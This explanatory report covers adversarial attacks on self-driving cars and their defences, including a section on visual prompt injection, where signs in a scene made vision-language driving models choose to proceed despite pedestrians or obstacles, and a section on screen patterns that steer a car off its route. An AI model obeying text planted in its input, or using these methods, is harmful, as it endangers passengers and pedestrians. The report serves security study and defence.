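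Results on recorded data poorly predicted what happened on the road. One disturbance, which randomly removed lidar points, reduced the detector's output to 74% of its usual detections on average, yet the car completed the route at every strength tested. Another added scattered false readings and left 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at every strength, twice by hitting something. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the detector's output. These gaps, which an average does not show, may have prevented the planner from settling on a path.

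Single-frame results overstated the danger in the 2023 stop-sign simulations, but these drives show that such results can also understate it. A tester who used recordings to choose the most dangerous disturbances would have missed some that made the real car crash.

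## What changes when a vehicle reasons with a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can help a car interpret signs and situations that its designers didn't plan for, but it can also mistake a stranger's sign for an instruction. Researchers have used signs of one or two words to make such a model choose to drive on while pedestrians were crossing. They tested this on photographs, not on a production car. Companies differ in how much control they give these models.

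### Situations outside the training data

A conventional driving system learns from examples, so it does worst where examples are scarce. NVIDIA (2026) calls these rare situations the "long tail" and argues that handling them requires a model that can reason about cause and effect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a burning vehicle with clear lanes around it. A system that looked only for free road might drive past the fire, while a vision-language model can suggest turning around.

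These models can also read signs that a detector has no category for. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke shows one answering whether a car may park in a spot at 4pm on a Wednesday. The model has to read the words on the sign and apply them to the day and time, which a detector trained to find "no parking" signs can't do.

### Signs that give orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe how such a model works with a formula that amounts to:

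y = F(V(I), T(p))

Here I is the camera image and p is the developer's written prompt, such as a question about what the car should do next. V and T convert the image and the prompt into numbers of the same kind, and the language model F processes them together to produce the answer y. If the image contains a poster with words on it, F can receive their meaning along with the developer's prompt. F then has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from text that is just part of the scene.

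Visual prompt injection means placing text in a scene so that the model treats it as an instruction. A car has to obey some text, such as a handwritten sign held up by a road worker, so it can't ignore all of it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this difficulty "trust boundary confusion" and gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign that tells a driving agent to turn right.

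Text that labels something falsely can also mislead a model, even if it contains no instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

The stickers and patches in earlier attacks exploit a particular network's weights and mean nothing to a person. An injected instruction works through its meaning, so the attacker doesn't need the weights and can change the wording without losing the effect. Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to make a driving model turn left. Passersby can also read the sign, which makes it easier to report than a pattern that looks like dirt, unless few people nearby know the language.

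Attackers can still use pixel patterns against vision-language models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes a bus shelter pattern designed to hide a pedestrian and a motorway billboard pattern designed to make the model recommend steering towards a barrier. Burbano and colleagues had little success with a pixel pattern in a drone-landing task. It worked in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%. But they tried it on a different model from the ones they attacked with text, so their results are weak evidence about which method is stronger.

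### One sign for many views

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that runs a physical machine. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the figures below come from its 2026 revision. Its method searches for the wording and the appearance of a sign together:

maximise, over π, the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = target

π stands for the sign's wording and appearance, g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, and f is the model under attack. The search therefore looks for one sign that produces the attacker's chosen answer in as many views as possible. The aim is the same as in expectation over transformation, but CHAI is a black-box attack, so the search has to proceed by trial. A second language model proposes short phrases and learns which ones worked, and an optimiser then tries combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on the regions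 that do best.

A sign designed to work across many images is somewhat less effective on those images than signs tailored to each one. In the drone-landing task, signs tailored to a single image succeeded in 84% of cases on the images they were made for but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed across many images succeeded in 73% of cases on the images used to design it and 71% on new ones.

A sign's appearance matters more than one would expect for an attack that relies on the meaning of its words. Burbano and colleagues showed the word "Proceed" to DriveLM, a driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. Pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model chose to proceed. The reason isn't yet clear, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading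 text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. Wording still made the bigger difference overall. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded in 6% of cases, well-chosen phrases in plain colours in 26%, and the full method in 73%.

### What the signs achieved

Burbano and colleagues attacked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. On the images used to design the signs, their best results were 81.8% for DriveLM and 72.8% for simulated drone landing. For aerial tracking, in which a drone searches for a particular police car, they report a best result of 95.5%, but the averages in their main results are 92.0% and 92.5%.

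The table shows the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on new images and in the researchers' tests of a small robotic car with printed signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, street photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
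| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The evidence that a sign can mislead GPT-4o is strong. The evidence is weaker for InternVL as a driver, because it gave the attacker's answer for a third of the street photographs with no sign in them. Adding the sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points, but each of the two rates varied by about 15 points. InternVL often chose a dangerous action without being attacked, which is a more basic problem than being misled by a sign.

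Unlike the driving attack, the aerial-tracking attack used a false label rather than an order. The researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, which might have fooled a person too.

In the robotic-car test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the car should have stopped. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle, and its output noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that "it is safe to move forward". Perception had worked, unlike in the case of a missed stop sign, so a lidar that confirmed the obstacle would have added no new information. A separate safety check that could overrule the model would have been more useful.

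The driving results come from still photographs with the sign added digitally. They show what the model would choose at one moment, but a real car would have more chances to choose correctly as it moved. Burbano and colleagues came closest to testing a whole journey with a simulated drone flight. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

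They assume that the attacker can query the target model and knows its system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model such as GPT-4o, but a carmaker's private model is harder to reach. An attacker might have to hire the car and show it one sign after another, which would make a long search slow and conspicuous. The good results on new images don't show that an attacker could succeed without querying the target model, because the model stayed the same throughout.

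### Leading a car off its route

Most attacks on self-driving cars try to cause a single mistake. *Beyond Crash*, from February 2026, tests whether an attacker can influence many decisions in a row and so bring the car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the car with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows optimised pixel patterns, not readable text, so this isn't visual prompt injection. One of the two driving models attacked, SimLingo, is a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model that also outputs the path to drive.

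Each pattern pushes the car's steering in one direction. The researchers designed the patterns to survive the worst conditions they could find:

minimise over δ the maximum over c of L(y*, f(x, δ, c))

Here x is the driving scene, δ is the pattern, c is a limited disturbance to the background and to other inputs such as GPS, and y* is the steering the attacker wants. L measures how far the model's output is from y*. The computer alternates between finding the disturbance that most weakens the pattern and adjusting the pattern to overcome it. Expectation over transformation would instead produce a pattern that works well on average.

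Even a robust pattern isn't enough to control the car for a whole route, because the car keeps replanning to return to its own route. The attacker's vehicle tracks the car through a rear camera, estimates how far the car has strayed from the attacker's route, and switches to the pattern that best corrects the difference. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker's vehicle turns the screen off so the car stops normally.

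In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack brought SimLingo to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It also succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against TCP, a model with a conventional image network and no language component, so reasoning in language gave no visible protection here. Across the two models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Some of the failures were simulator crashes. The driving looked fairly normal. The car ran no red lights, though it failed to make a proper second stop at two of five stop signs.

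The attack failed in 3 of the 14 weather and lighting conditions tested on one route. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two, and in the third a low sun reflected off the screen and changed its colours.

The main results apply to an attacker with access to the target model's weights or to a very similar model. When the researchers tested patterns made for one version of TCP on two others, the cars still covered 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. An ordinary software update is therefore a poor defence, but this test doesn't show that the patterns would work on an unrelated system.

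The physical test was much more limited. A phone screen on one small indoor car made another small car steer left and right as intended, but the second car ran TCP and was set to drive straight rather than follow a route. The cars attacked in the simulator also relied mainly on one front camera. A robotaxi operator could notice the diversion by comparing the car's position with its planned route, and the attacker would have to stay in front of the car for the whole trip.

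### Who controls the car?

Waymo's vision-language model, which the company trained using Google's Gemini, works beside a faster module that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both feed a third component that generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the vision-language model's contribution "hints" and says that such models are too slow to control the car directly and, used alone, too poor at spatial reasoning. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says the faster module is needed when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car and "milliseconds really matter". The full models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones with the same structure to run on board.

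Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs in the vehicle and drives it under a person's supervision. Li Auto's *2025 Annual Report* says that the company began full-scale deployment of this "VLA Driver" in September 2025, across the cars with its AD Max driver assistance. A second version began rolling out to nearly one million users in September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

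NVIDIA's Alpamayo models mainly help with training. They can produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes them as "teacher" models that run in the cloud. Developers use them to train smaller models for the car, label data, or grade other systems. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

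It is less clear whether Tesla uses a vision-language model. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that version 14.2 of the company's Full Self-Driving software already includes part of a planned reasoning feature, according to Teslarati's *Tesla AI Head says future FSD feature has already partially shipped*. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that the feature helps the car reroute around construction and choose parking spaces, and that drivers must still supervise. "Reasoning" could describe a vision-language model or some other design.

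### From research models to cars on the road

Burbano and colleagues attacked systems that use a general-purpose model's answer as the driving command. Of the production systems above, Li Auto's is probably the most similar, since its model drives the car. But Li Auto trained that model for driving, and an attacker can't query it as easily as GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues argue that training for a specific task doesn't in itself remove the weakness, though they didn't test this. The attacks' success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for Li Auto's cars, but they are a good reason to test those cars with misleading signs.

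GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models could be more or less vulnerable to the signs. Burbano and colleagues attribute the signs' greater success against GPT-4o on new images to that model's better reading of text. Better reading alone would make newer models more vulnerable, but better judgement about which signs to obey would counter that effect.

An attack on Waymo's model would have to get through more stages. The sign would have to mislead the model, the resulting hint would have to change the planned path, and the path would have to pass the final check. Because lidar and radar also detect what is ahead, a sign that read "proceed" would be unlikely to send the car into a pedestrian. An attack that makes the car stop or turn around unnecessarily is harder to rule out. An unnecessary detour can be legal and cause no collision, so a check for collisions and traffic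 violations might let it through.

Text in a scene can also cause harm by making a model reason for too long. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies this effect in robots. The delay matters more if the car waits for the model's output before braking than if a faster system handles immediate dangers, as at Waymo.

Much of the security of cars built with Alpamayo depends on what the smaller model keeps from its teacher. NVIDIA has published the teachers' weights, so researchers can look for weaknesses before the cars are on sale. The weights also give attackers a model for designing transfer attacks, which may resemble the car's own model more closely than the public detectors used against production cars so far. If the smaller model can't read text in the scene, injected instructions won't affect it, but it also won't be able to read a road worker's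 handwritten sign.

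## Who would attack a vehicle's perception, and has it happened?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack using an adversarial example against an automated vehicle on a public road. People have interfered with robotaxis many times, but they used traffic cones, eggs, fire and their own bodies. The known cases in which printed patterns, projections or lasers fooled a vehicle were research demonstrations.

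Self-driving cars also make mistakes with no attacker involved. On 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo drove through a Denver street market while vendors were setting up. The organisers said that it drove around the barricades, but the broadcaster KDVR reported that the barricades stood open for vendors and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign (The Machine Record, *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market*). Neither account shows whether the car failed to detect the sign or detected it and kept going. Nobody was hurt, and market staff guided the car back onto the street (WGAU, *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market*, 2026).

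### Cones and eggs

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group campaigns against cars in general, and it began using the cones shortly before a state vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, could expand in the city. A coned car flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

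Mission Local (2023) followed four members for an evening in which they stopped three cars. The group stopped about ten on its best night that week. Members tried not to stop cars carrying passengers, or to stop any car at a bus stop or in the middle of a junction. They sometimes missed passengers behind dark windows, and one woman swore at them from inside a Waymo.

Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man has egged Waymo's cars at least 30 times since the company launched its Denver service in September 2026. He blocks a car with his Toyota Corolla and traffic cones, then throws eggs at it. The district attorney's office saw no crime "because there was no damage". Waymo disagrees because it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning.

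*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that officials are still collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man. His Corolla is registered to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, so he may resent the competition, but nobody has established his motive.

### Why a cone works

The cones in these cases were real, and the cars probably detected them correctly. A cone usually marks a hazard, so a cautious planner stops the car rather than driving over the cone or trying an uncertain route around it. A human driver would get out and move the cone, but a robotaxi has to wait for help.

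That explanation is partly a guess. KQED reports that neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why cones worked, and Waymo told Mission Local that the protesters had misunderstood how its cars operate. A cone on the bonnet might also stop a car by blocking a camera's view. Even then, stopping would be a sensible response and wouldn't require a neural network to misread anything.

Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, found that ordinary objects on the road could make driving software behave dangerously, for example by stopping abruptly or swerving. He attributed this partly to deliberately cautious programming. Wan studied open-source software, so his findings may not apply to the software Waymo and Cruise use.

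Better perception wouldn't stop the cone tactic, because a network that recognised every object perfectly would still detect a cone. Making the planner less cautious might help, but it would also make the car more dangerous around real roadworks.

### Hiding a car from a roadside camera

Adversarial patterns have been used outside the laboratory, though against roadside surveillance cameras rather than self-driving cars. In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen showed that computer-generated patterns could hide a car from these cameras. His targets included Flock's licence-plate readers, which let police look up where a driver has been. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports that Swearingen ran 31 million tests over a year.

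His method repeatedly generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object underneath. The patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, according to TechSpot.

A Flock camera was harder to fool. Carscoops (2026) describes a later test with a Toyota Yaris, which the camera detected with over 90% confidence without a wrap. Swearingen said the camera saves a photo only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the wrap seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Success against public detectors did not reliably predict success against the commercial product, and the same was true in the tests of altered signs on production cars.

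This was a public demonstration rather than an attack, and the camera was not driving anything. But it shows that avoiding surveillance gives some people a practical reason to develop adversarial patterns. A wrap made for that purpose could also make the car harder for other vehicles' cameras to detect, because a pattern that fools one detector sometimes fools others. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that other opponents of the cameras have used the cruder method of vandalizing them.

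### Who might attack, and why

Apart from the pranks, protests and obstruction already seen, the motives in this table are hypothetical.

| Attacker | Possible gain | What a perception attack would need | Crude means that already serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters | Amusement or a popular video | A pattern that someone else has designed | Standing in front of the car |
| Protesters | Publicity and disruption | A pattern that works on the fleet's software | Traffic cones |
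| Robbers | Access to a passenger or cargo | A false obstacle, or control over the car's route | Blocking the road |
| Fraudsters | Compensation for a staged crash | An error at a chosen moment | Braking sharply in front of another car |
| Competitors | Damage to a rival's reputation | Errors that look like ordinary failures | Publicising the rival's real errors |
| States | Disruption, or harm to a chosen person | Cars to study and specialists to study them | Sabotage, or breaking into the fleet's computers |

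Pranksters and protesters have little reason to make an adversarial example. Safe Street Rebel had many tech workers as members, according to Mission Local, so it probably didn't choose cones for lack of technical skill. One organiser told reporters that the group liked the image of a car backed by billions of dollars being "disabled by a common traffic cone". An adversarial pattern would have made a much worse protest because nobody could have seen it working.

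Someone who wants to rob a passenger can stop the car just by standing in the road. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stopped a car this way and demanded the passenger's phone number. In Austin, a group spent nearly 20 minutes trying to force its way into a Waymo, according to Motor1. Both incidents show how easily people can trap a car that won't drive at them, though neither was a robbery.

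A robber who diverted a car instead of blocking it might get the victim to a quiet place before they noticed anything wrong. *Beyond Crash*, which demonstrated such a diversion in simulation, suggests three possible targets: a passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive vehicle. The attacker would need a map and street-level images of the city to prepare the patterns. *Beyond Crash* argues that the screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle wouldn't look strange, since some vehicles already carry digital advertisements.

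Even so, the attacker's vehicle would be in front of the target's cameras for the whole trip. In Denver, police had photos and video of the man and had traced his car's registration. Most robbers would do better with a quick ambush, so the diversion makes sense mainly for a valuable target and a well-prepared attacker.

A fraudster might have a better reason to attack perception. If they brake sharply to make a robotaxi hit them, its cameras will record the braking. If a pattern on their car made the robotaxi brake late instead, the crash might look like the software's fault. But the cameras would record the pattern too, and the fraudster would have to be in the car when it was hit.

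A competitor that attacked a rival's vehicles to expose their mistakes would be taking a large legal risk, when it could probably document such mistakes lawfully. Safe Street Rebel catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders by Waymo and Cruise vehicles that happened without any cones, and a rival company could do the same.

States are the most capable of these attackers. They could buy the target vehicles, reverse-engineer the software and test patterns in private. They also have more alternatives to attacking perception than anyone else, such as breaking into an operator's computers, which could affect a whole fleet at once.

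### Why not just knock the sign over?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to what attackers would actually do. They mainly criticised research on defences against tiny changes to an image. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction does not need to keep the change tiny and can do almost anything to a road sign there.

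They extended the argument to the visible stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had designed for stop signs. Those stickers take effort and expertise to make, and they may not work on the car's own network. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is easier, and throwing a brick at the car would be simpler still. A knocked-down sign is missing from every angle and in any light, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about printing errors or the weather.

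The second part of their argument concerns ordinary safety. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some signs that nobody has touched. Designers therefore already have to make cars that can handle a missed stop sign. Hiding the sign with an adversarial pattern should achieve little against a car that can do this, and an attacker doesn't need the pattern if the car can't.

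That argument is strong for stop signs but weaker for attacks that create a false sign, because a car that copes well with missing signs may still obey a fake one. An attacker could also create a false sign by a crude method, such as putting up an ordinary copy of a speed limit sign, but human drivers would see it too.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) makes the same objection, with a plastic sheet in place of the bag, but adds that covering or removing a sign would probably fool some people too. Gilmer and colleagues also conceded that a less noticeable change might be easier to deny and go undetected for longer. An adversarial example is therefore worth the effort only if the attacker needs one of these advantages.

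### When would the harder method pay?

Deniability matters most to fraudsters, competitors and states, who need a failure to look like an accident. If a stop sign disappears and a car then crashes, investigators will probably ask who took the sign, but they may blame the software if the sign is still there with some marks on it. Deniability doesn't help protesters, who want people to know what they did.

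A printed pattern is also physical evidence. Anyone who recovers it can test it on a neural network, and a pattern that fools the target car much more often than random marks do would be hard to explain as graffiti. Projected light leaves less evidence, although the car's cameras may have recorded it. Attackers also have less need for deniability when the crude method carries little legal risk. The Denver man acted openly about 30 times, and prosecutors still weren't sure that he had committed a crime.

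Another possible advantage of adversarial examples is that they can affect machines without affecting people, but this is mainly useful to someone who wants a crash. A competitor, or a protester who wanted to embarrass robotaxis without endangering human drivers, might also value it, but a cone already does much the same, because a person can move it and a driverless car can't. The crude methods have no good equivalent for making a robotaxi *fail* to stop while human drivers carry on as normal.

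Some attackers would also need to target a particular vehicle. *SLAP* (2020), which proposes projecting light onto a stop sign, points out that a sticker would affect every passing car and soon arouse suspicion. An attacker could switch a projector on for one car and then off again. This could suit a state or a robber with a specific victim, if they knew the victim's route and had a clear view of the sign.

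A pattern that stays up for a long time helps attackers who want many failures, mostly competitors and states, whereas a robber needs only one. The evidence on how long a pattern would stay up is mixed. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on road signs are fairly common and that nobody rushes to remove them. Such ordinary stickers may survive for months because they are too small to matter. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) considers it a significant challenge to keep an adversarial patch in place for long without detection, because the most effective patches tend to cover the sign's main content. It proposes confining the pattern to the sign's edge.

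A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Take a junction that robotaxis from one fleet pass 30 times a day. Someone knocks over the stop sign, every car fails to stop, and the city replaces the sign after one day:

30 × 1 = 30 failures

Now suppose that the attacker alters the sign instead and it stays up for 30 days. Going by the hiding attacks tested on production cars, the pattern has a 1 in 15 chance of working on this fleet:

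30 × 30 × 1/15 = 60 expected failures

The altered sign causes more failures on average, but 14 times out of 15 it causes none. An attacker who could first test the pattern on the same software would expect 900 failures. If the operator noticed and fixed the problem within a day, even a tested pattern would cause only 30, the same as knocking the sign over. Persistence is therefore a large advantage only for a patient attacker with access to a target car.

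An attacker can also reuse a working pattern by printing it again and putting it up at other junctions. The man in Denver had to find and block each car himself, and managed about 30 incidents in under three months. But crude methods spread easily too. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a TikTok video in which Safe Street Rebel showed how to stop a car with a cone. Any viewer could copy the method, whatever software the car was running, whereas a software update might make a printed pattern useless.

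The objection that attackers have easier ways to get what they want therefore seems right about pranksters, protesters and most robbers. It is less convincing for states, and perhaps for a few fraudsters and competitors, because they may need failures that nobody recognises as attacks. These attackers are probably far fewer, but they could do more harm.

### Would anyone recognise an attack?

The attackers with the best reasons to use adversarial examples are also the ones whose attacks would be hardest to find. This makes the lack of confirmed cases weaker evidence that no attacks have happened.

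How weak depends on the chance that someone would identify an attack and make it public. If there have been n attacks and each had an independent probability d of becoming known, the probability of having no known cases is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If there had been 20 attacks, each with a 50% chance of being discovered, the probability that none would be discovered is about one in a million. If each had a 2% chance, the probability is 67%. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that are easy to recognise, but weak evidence against rare ones that nobody checks for.

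To confirm that someone had altered a stop sign to make a car miss it, an investigator would need the camera images and the version of the software that the car was running. They would then have to compare how the network responded to the altered sign, a clean sign and a sign with harmless marks. An investigator who only watched the video would probably record an ordinary perception error, because they would see what looked like a slightly dirty stop sign that the car had missed. If the car had crossed the junction safely, there might be no investigation at all, since a duty to report crashes wouldn't cover the incident.

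False obstacles are easier to notice, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that attacks creating them are rare. It is also fairly good evidence that people who want publicity have not succeeded, since they would have announced it.

In the cases recorded so far, people openly hostile to robotaxis have used cones and eggs against them. These cases became known through cameras, witnesses and the protesters' own videos, all of which a careful attacker would try to avoid, so we can't use them to judge what a careful attacker has done.

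## What defences exist, and what do they cost?

In recent tests, the best defences cut the success rate of adversarial patches on stop signs from around 70% to below 20%. Defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary signs, add computing time, or both, and many fail against attacks their designers didn't plan for. A car that detects an attack also needs a safe way to respond, and stopping in the road can be dangerous.

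How well a defence performs in tests depends on what the attacker knows. A defence often looks good against a patch designed for an undefended network. An adaptive attack, designed to get around the defence, is a harder and fairer test, since an attacker can buy a car and study it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows a network attacked images with their correct labels, so that it learns to get them right. The attacker's problem sits inside the training problem:

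minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of images, the computer finds the change δ that raises the loss L as much as possible, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the changed images. It repeats both steps many times because changing the weights creates new weak points. This all happens before the network is installed in the car, so it adds no running time on the road.

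In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on patched stop signs, then digitally added patches to several kinds of object. The table shows how often the patches succeeded. SysAdv is the attack Wang and colleagues redesigned in 2023 around a car's braking distance.

| Patched object | No defence | Trained on patched stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
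| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |

The detector learned to resist patches mainly on stop signs. Some of the protection carried over to traffic lights and cars, but none to people. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, with average precision dropping from 0.562 to 0.539. But Wu and colleagues designed these patches on the undefended detector, so the table doesn't show how well the defended one would resist an adaptive attack.

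Attacks that change every pixel are harder to resist. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested RobustDet, a network design that learns to process normal and attacked images differently. Its detection score on normal images was 19.8 out of 100, a third lower than the standard network's 30.2. When the researchers attacked each network directly, the standard network scored 0.18 and RobustDet scored 6.2, which is still nearly useless. The researchers, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, were comparing RobustDet with their own defence, and they say better settings might improve RobustDet's results.

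### A guarantee against small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a stated size can change its answer on a given image. PatchCleanser, from 2022, does this by covering parts of the image and checking whether the answers agree:

1. Cover one square of the image and classify what remains. Repeat with the square in 36 overlapping positions.
2. If all 36 answers agree, accept that answer.
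3. If they don't, take each version that disagrees with the majority and add a second square in every position. If its answer never changes, accept it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes that test, go with the majority.

The squares overlap enough that one of them always covers the whole patch. Suppose a patch makes a network read a stop sign as an 80 limit. When a square covers the patch, the network reads "stop", and it keeps doing so wherever the second square goes, because no patch is left to interfere. PatchCleanser therefore accepts "stop" even if the network reads all 35 other versions as "80". It rejects a wrong minority answer because one of the second squares will cover the patch and change the answer.

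The proof needs the network to classify the clean sign correctly under every single square and every pair of squares:

36 + (36 × 35) / 2 = 666 versions

If it gets all 666 right, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

PatchCleanser originally certified 62.1% of images from ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, against patches covering 2% of the picture, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Traffic signs are much harder. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German signs with a normally trained network. A square over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the network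 on signs partly covered by squares raised the certified share to 60.0%.

The price was accuracy on clean signs, which fell from 99.2% with no defence to 93.7%. That is about eight times as many errors. Against actual patches, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.7%. If a share q of signs carry patches, the defence improves overall accuracy only when:

9.1 × q > 5.5 × (1 − q), which means q > 38%

The patches in that test were fairly weak. But even if an attack always fooled the undefended network, and the defended network was right only on its certified 60%, the threshold would still be about 8% of signs. No ordinary road has that many altered signs. This calculation counts all errors as equally harmful, though an error that an attacker has planned for a particular junction may be worse than a random one. Even so, this defence seems better suited to double-checking suspicious signs than to reading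 every sign.

Masking defences also add a lot of running time. PatchCleanser needs at least 36 runs of the network for each sign in each frame, or 720 runs a second per sign at 20 frames a second. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, a similar defence for object detectors, took about 97 times as long as the undefended detector. Even with ObjectSeeker, the detector missed or misread the stop sign in 60% to 76% of cases under the three strongest attacks, because the defence works poorly against patches that overlap the object.

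The guarantee in the traffic sign study covers one square patch with 2.4% of the image's area. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the image, that patch is a sticker about 12 cm across. The guarantee doesn't cover several stickers in different places, as in RP2, or a projection over the whole sign. Saxena and colleagues also used only digital patches.

Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. A patch may still change the network's answer, but doing so will set off a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents a method that can certify almost all the images the network classifies correctly, on data sets that include traffic signs. The car then needs a way to respond to the warning.

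### Looking for contradictions

Consistency checks leave the network unchanged and compare its output with evidence from another sensor, an earlier frame, a map or a second network. For instance, lidar can show that an apparent pedestrian is only a projected image.

Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm compared an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation network, which traces outlines. An object counts as consistent if both networks find it in roughly the same place and give it the same label. The score for the whole image is:

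C = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

D is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and S is the same share for the segmentation network. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and six match, then D is 0.6, S is 0.75 and C is about 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

For one pair of networks, clean images scored 0.91 on average, and attacks on either network alone lowered the score to 0.1 or less. In the adaptive attack, the researchers tried to fool both networks in the same way, which ruined the accuracy of both but raised the score only to 0.52. The check would still have scored an attacked image lower than a clean one about 95% of the time. It ran at 20 frames a second. It doesn't alter the networks' output, so it reduces ordinary accuracy only through false alarms.

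These attacks changed the whole image and scrambled many objects at once, whereas a patch that hides one sign has a much smaller effect on the score. If ten objects are in view and only the detector misses the stop sign, then D is 1, S is 0.9 and C is 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If both networks miss it, C is 1. The check probably works better on a quiet road with few objects. Chen and colleagues drove a test vehicle towards a printed adversarial stop sign, and their system detected the attack in real time. It only logged the alert, so the test doesn't show how a car should react.

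Wu and colleagues' main defence checks whether changes between successive frames are physically plausible. A real sign usually leaves the camera's view gradually, while a patched one can vanish suddenly from the detector's output. If a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system turns on up to ten alternative detectors. It generates these from random numbers, so an attacker can't know them in advance.

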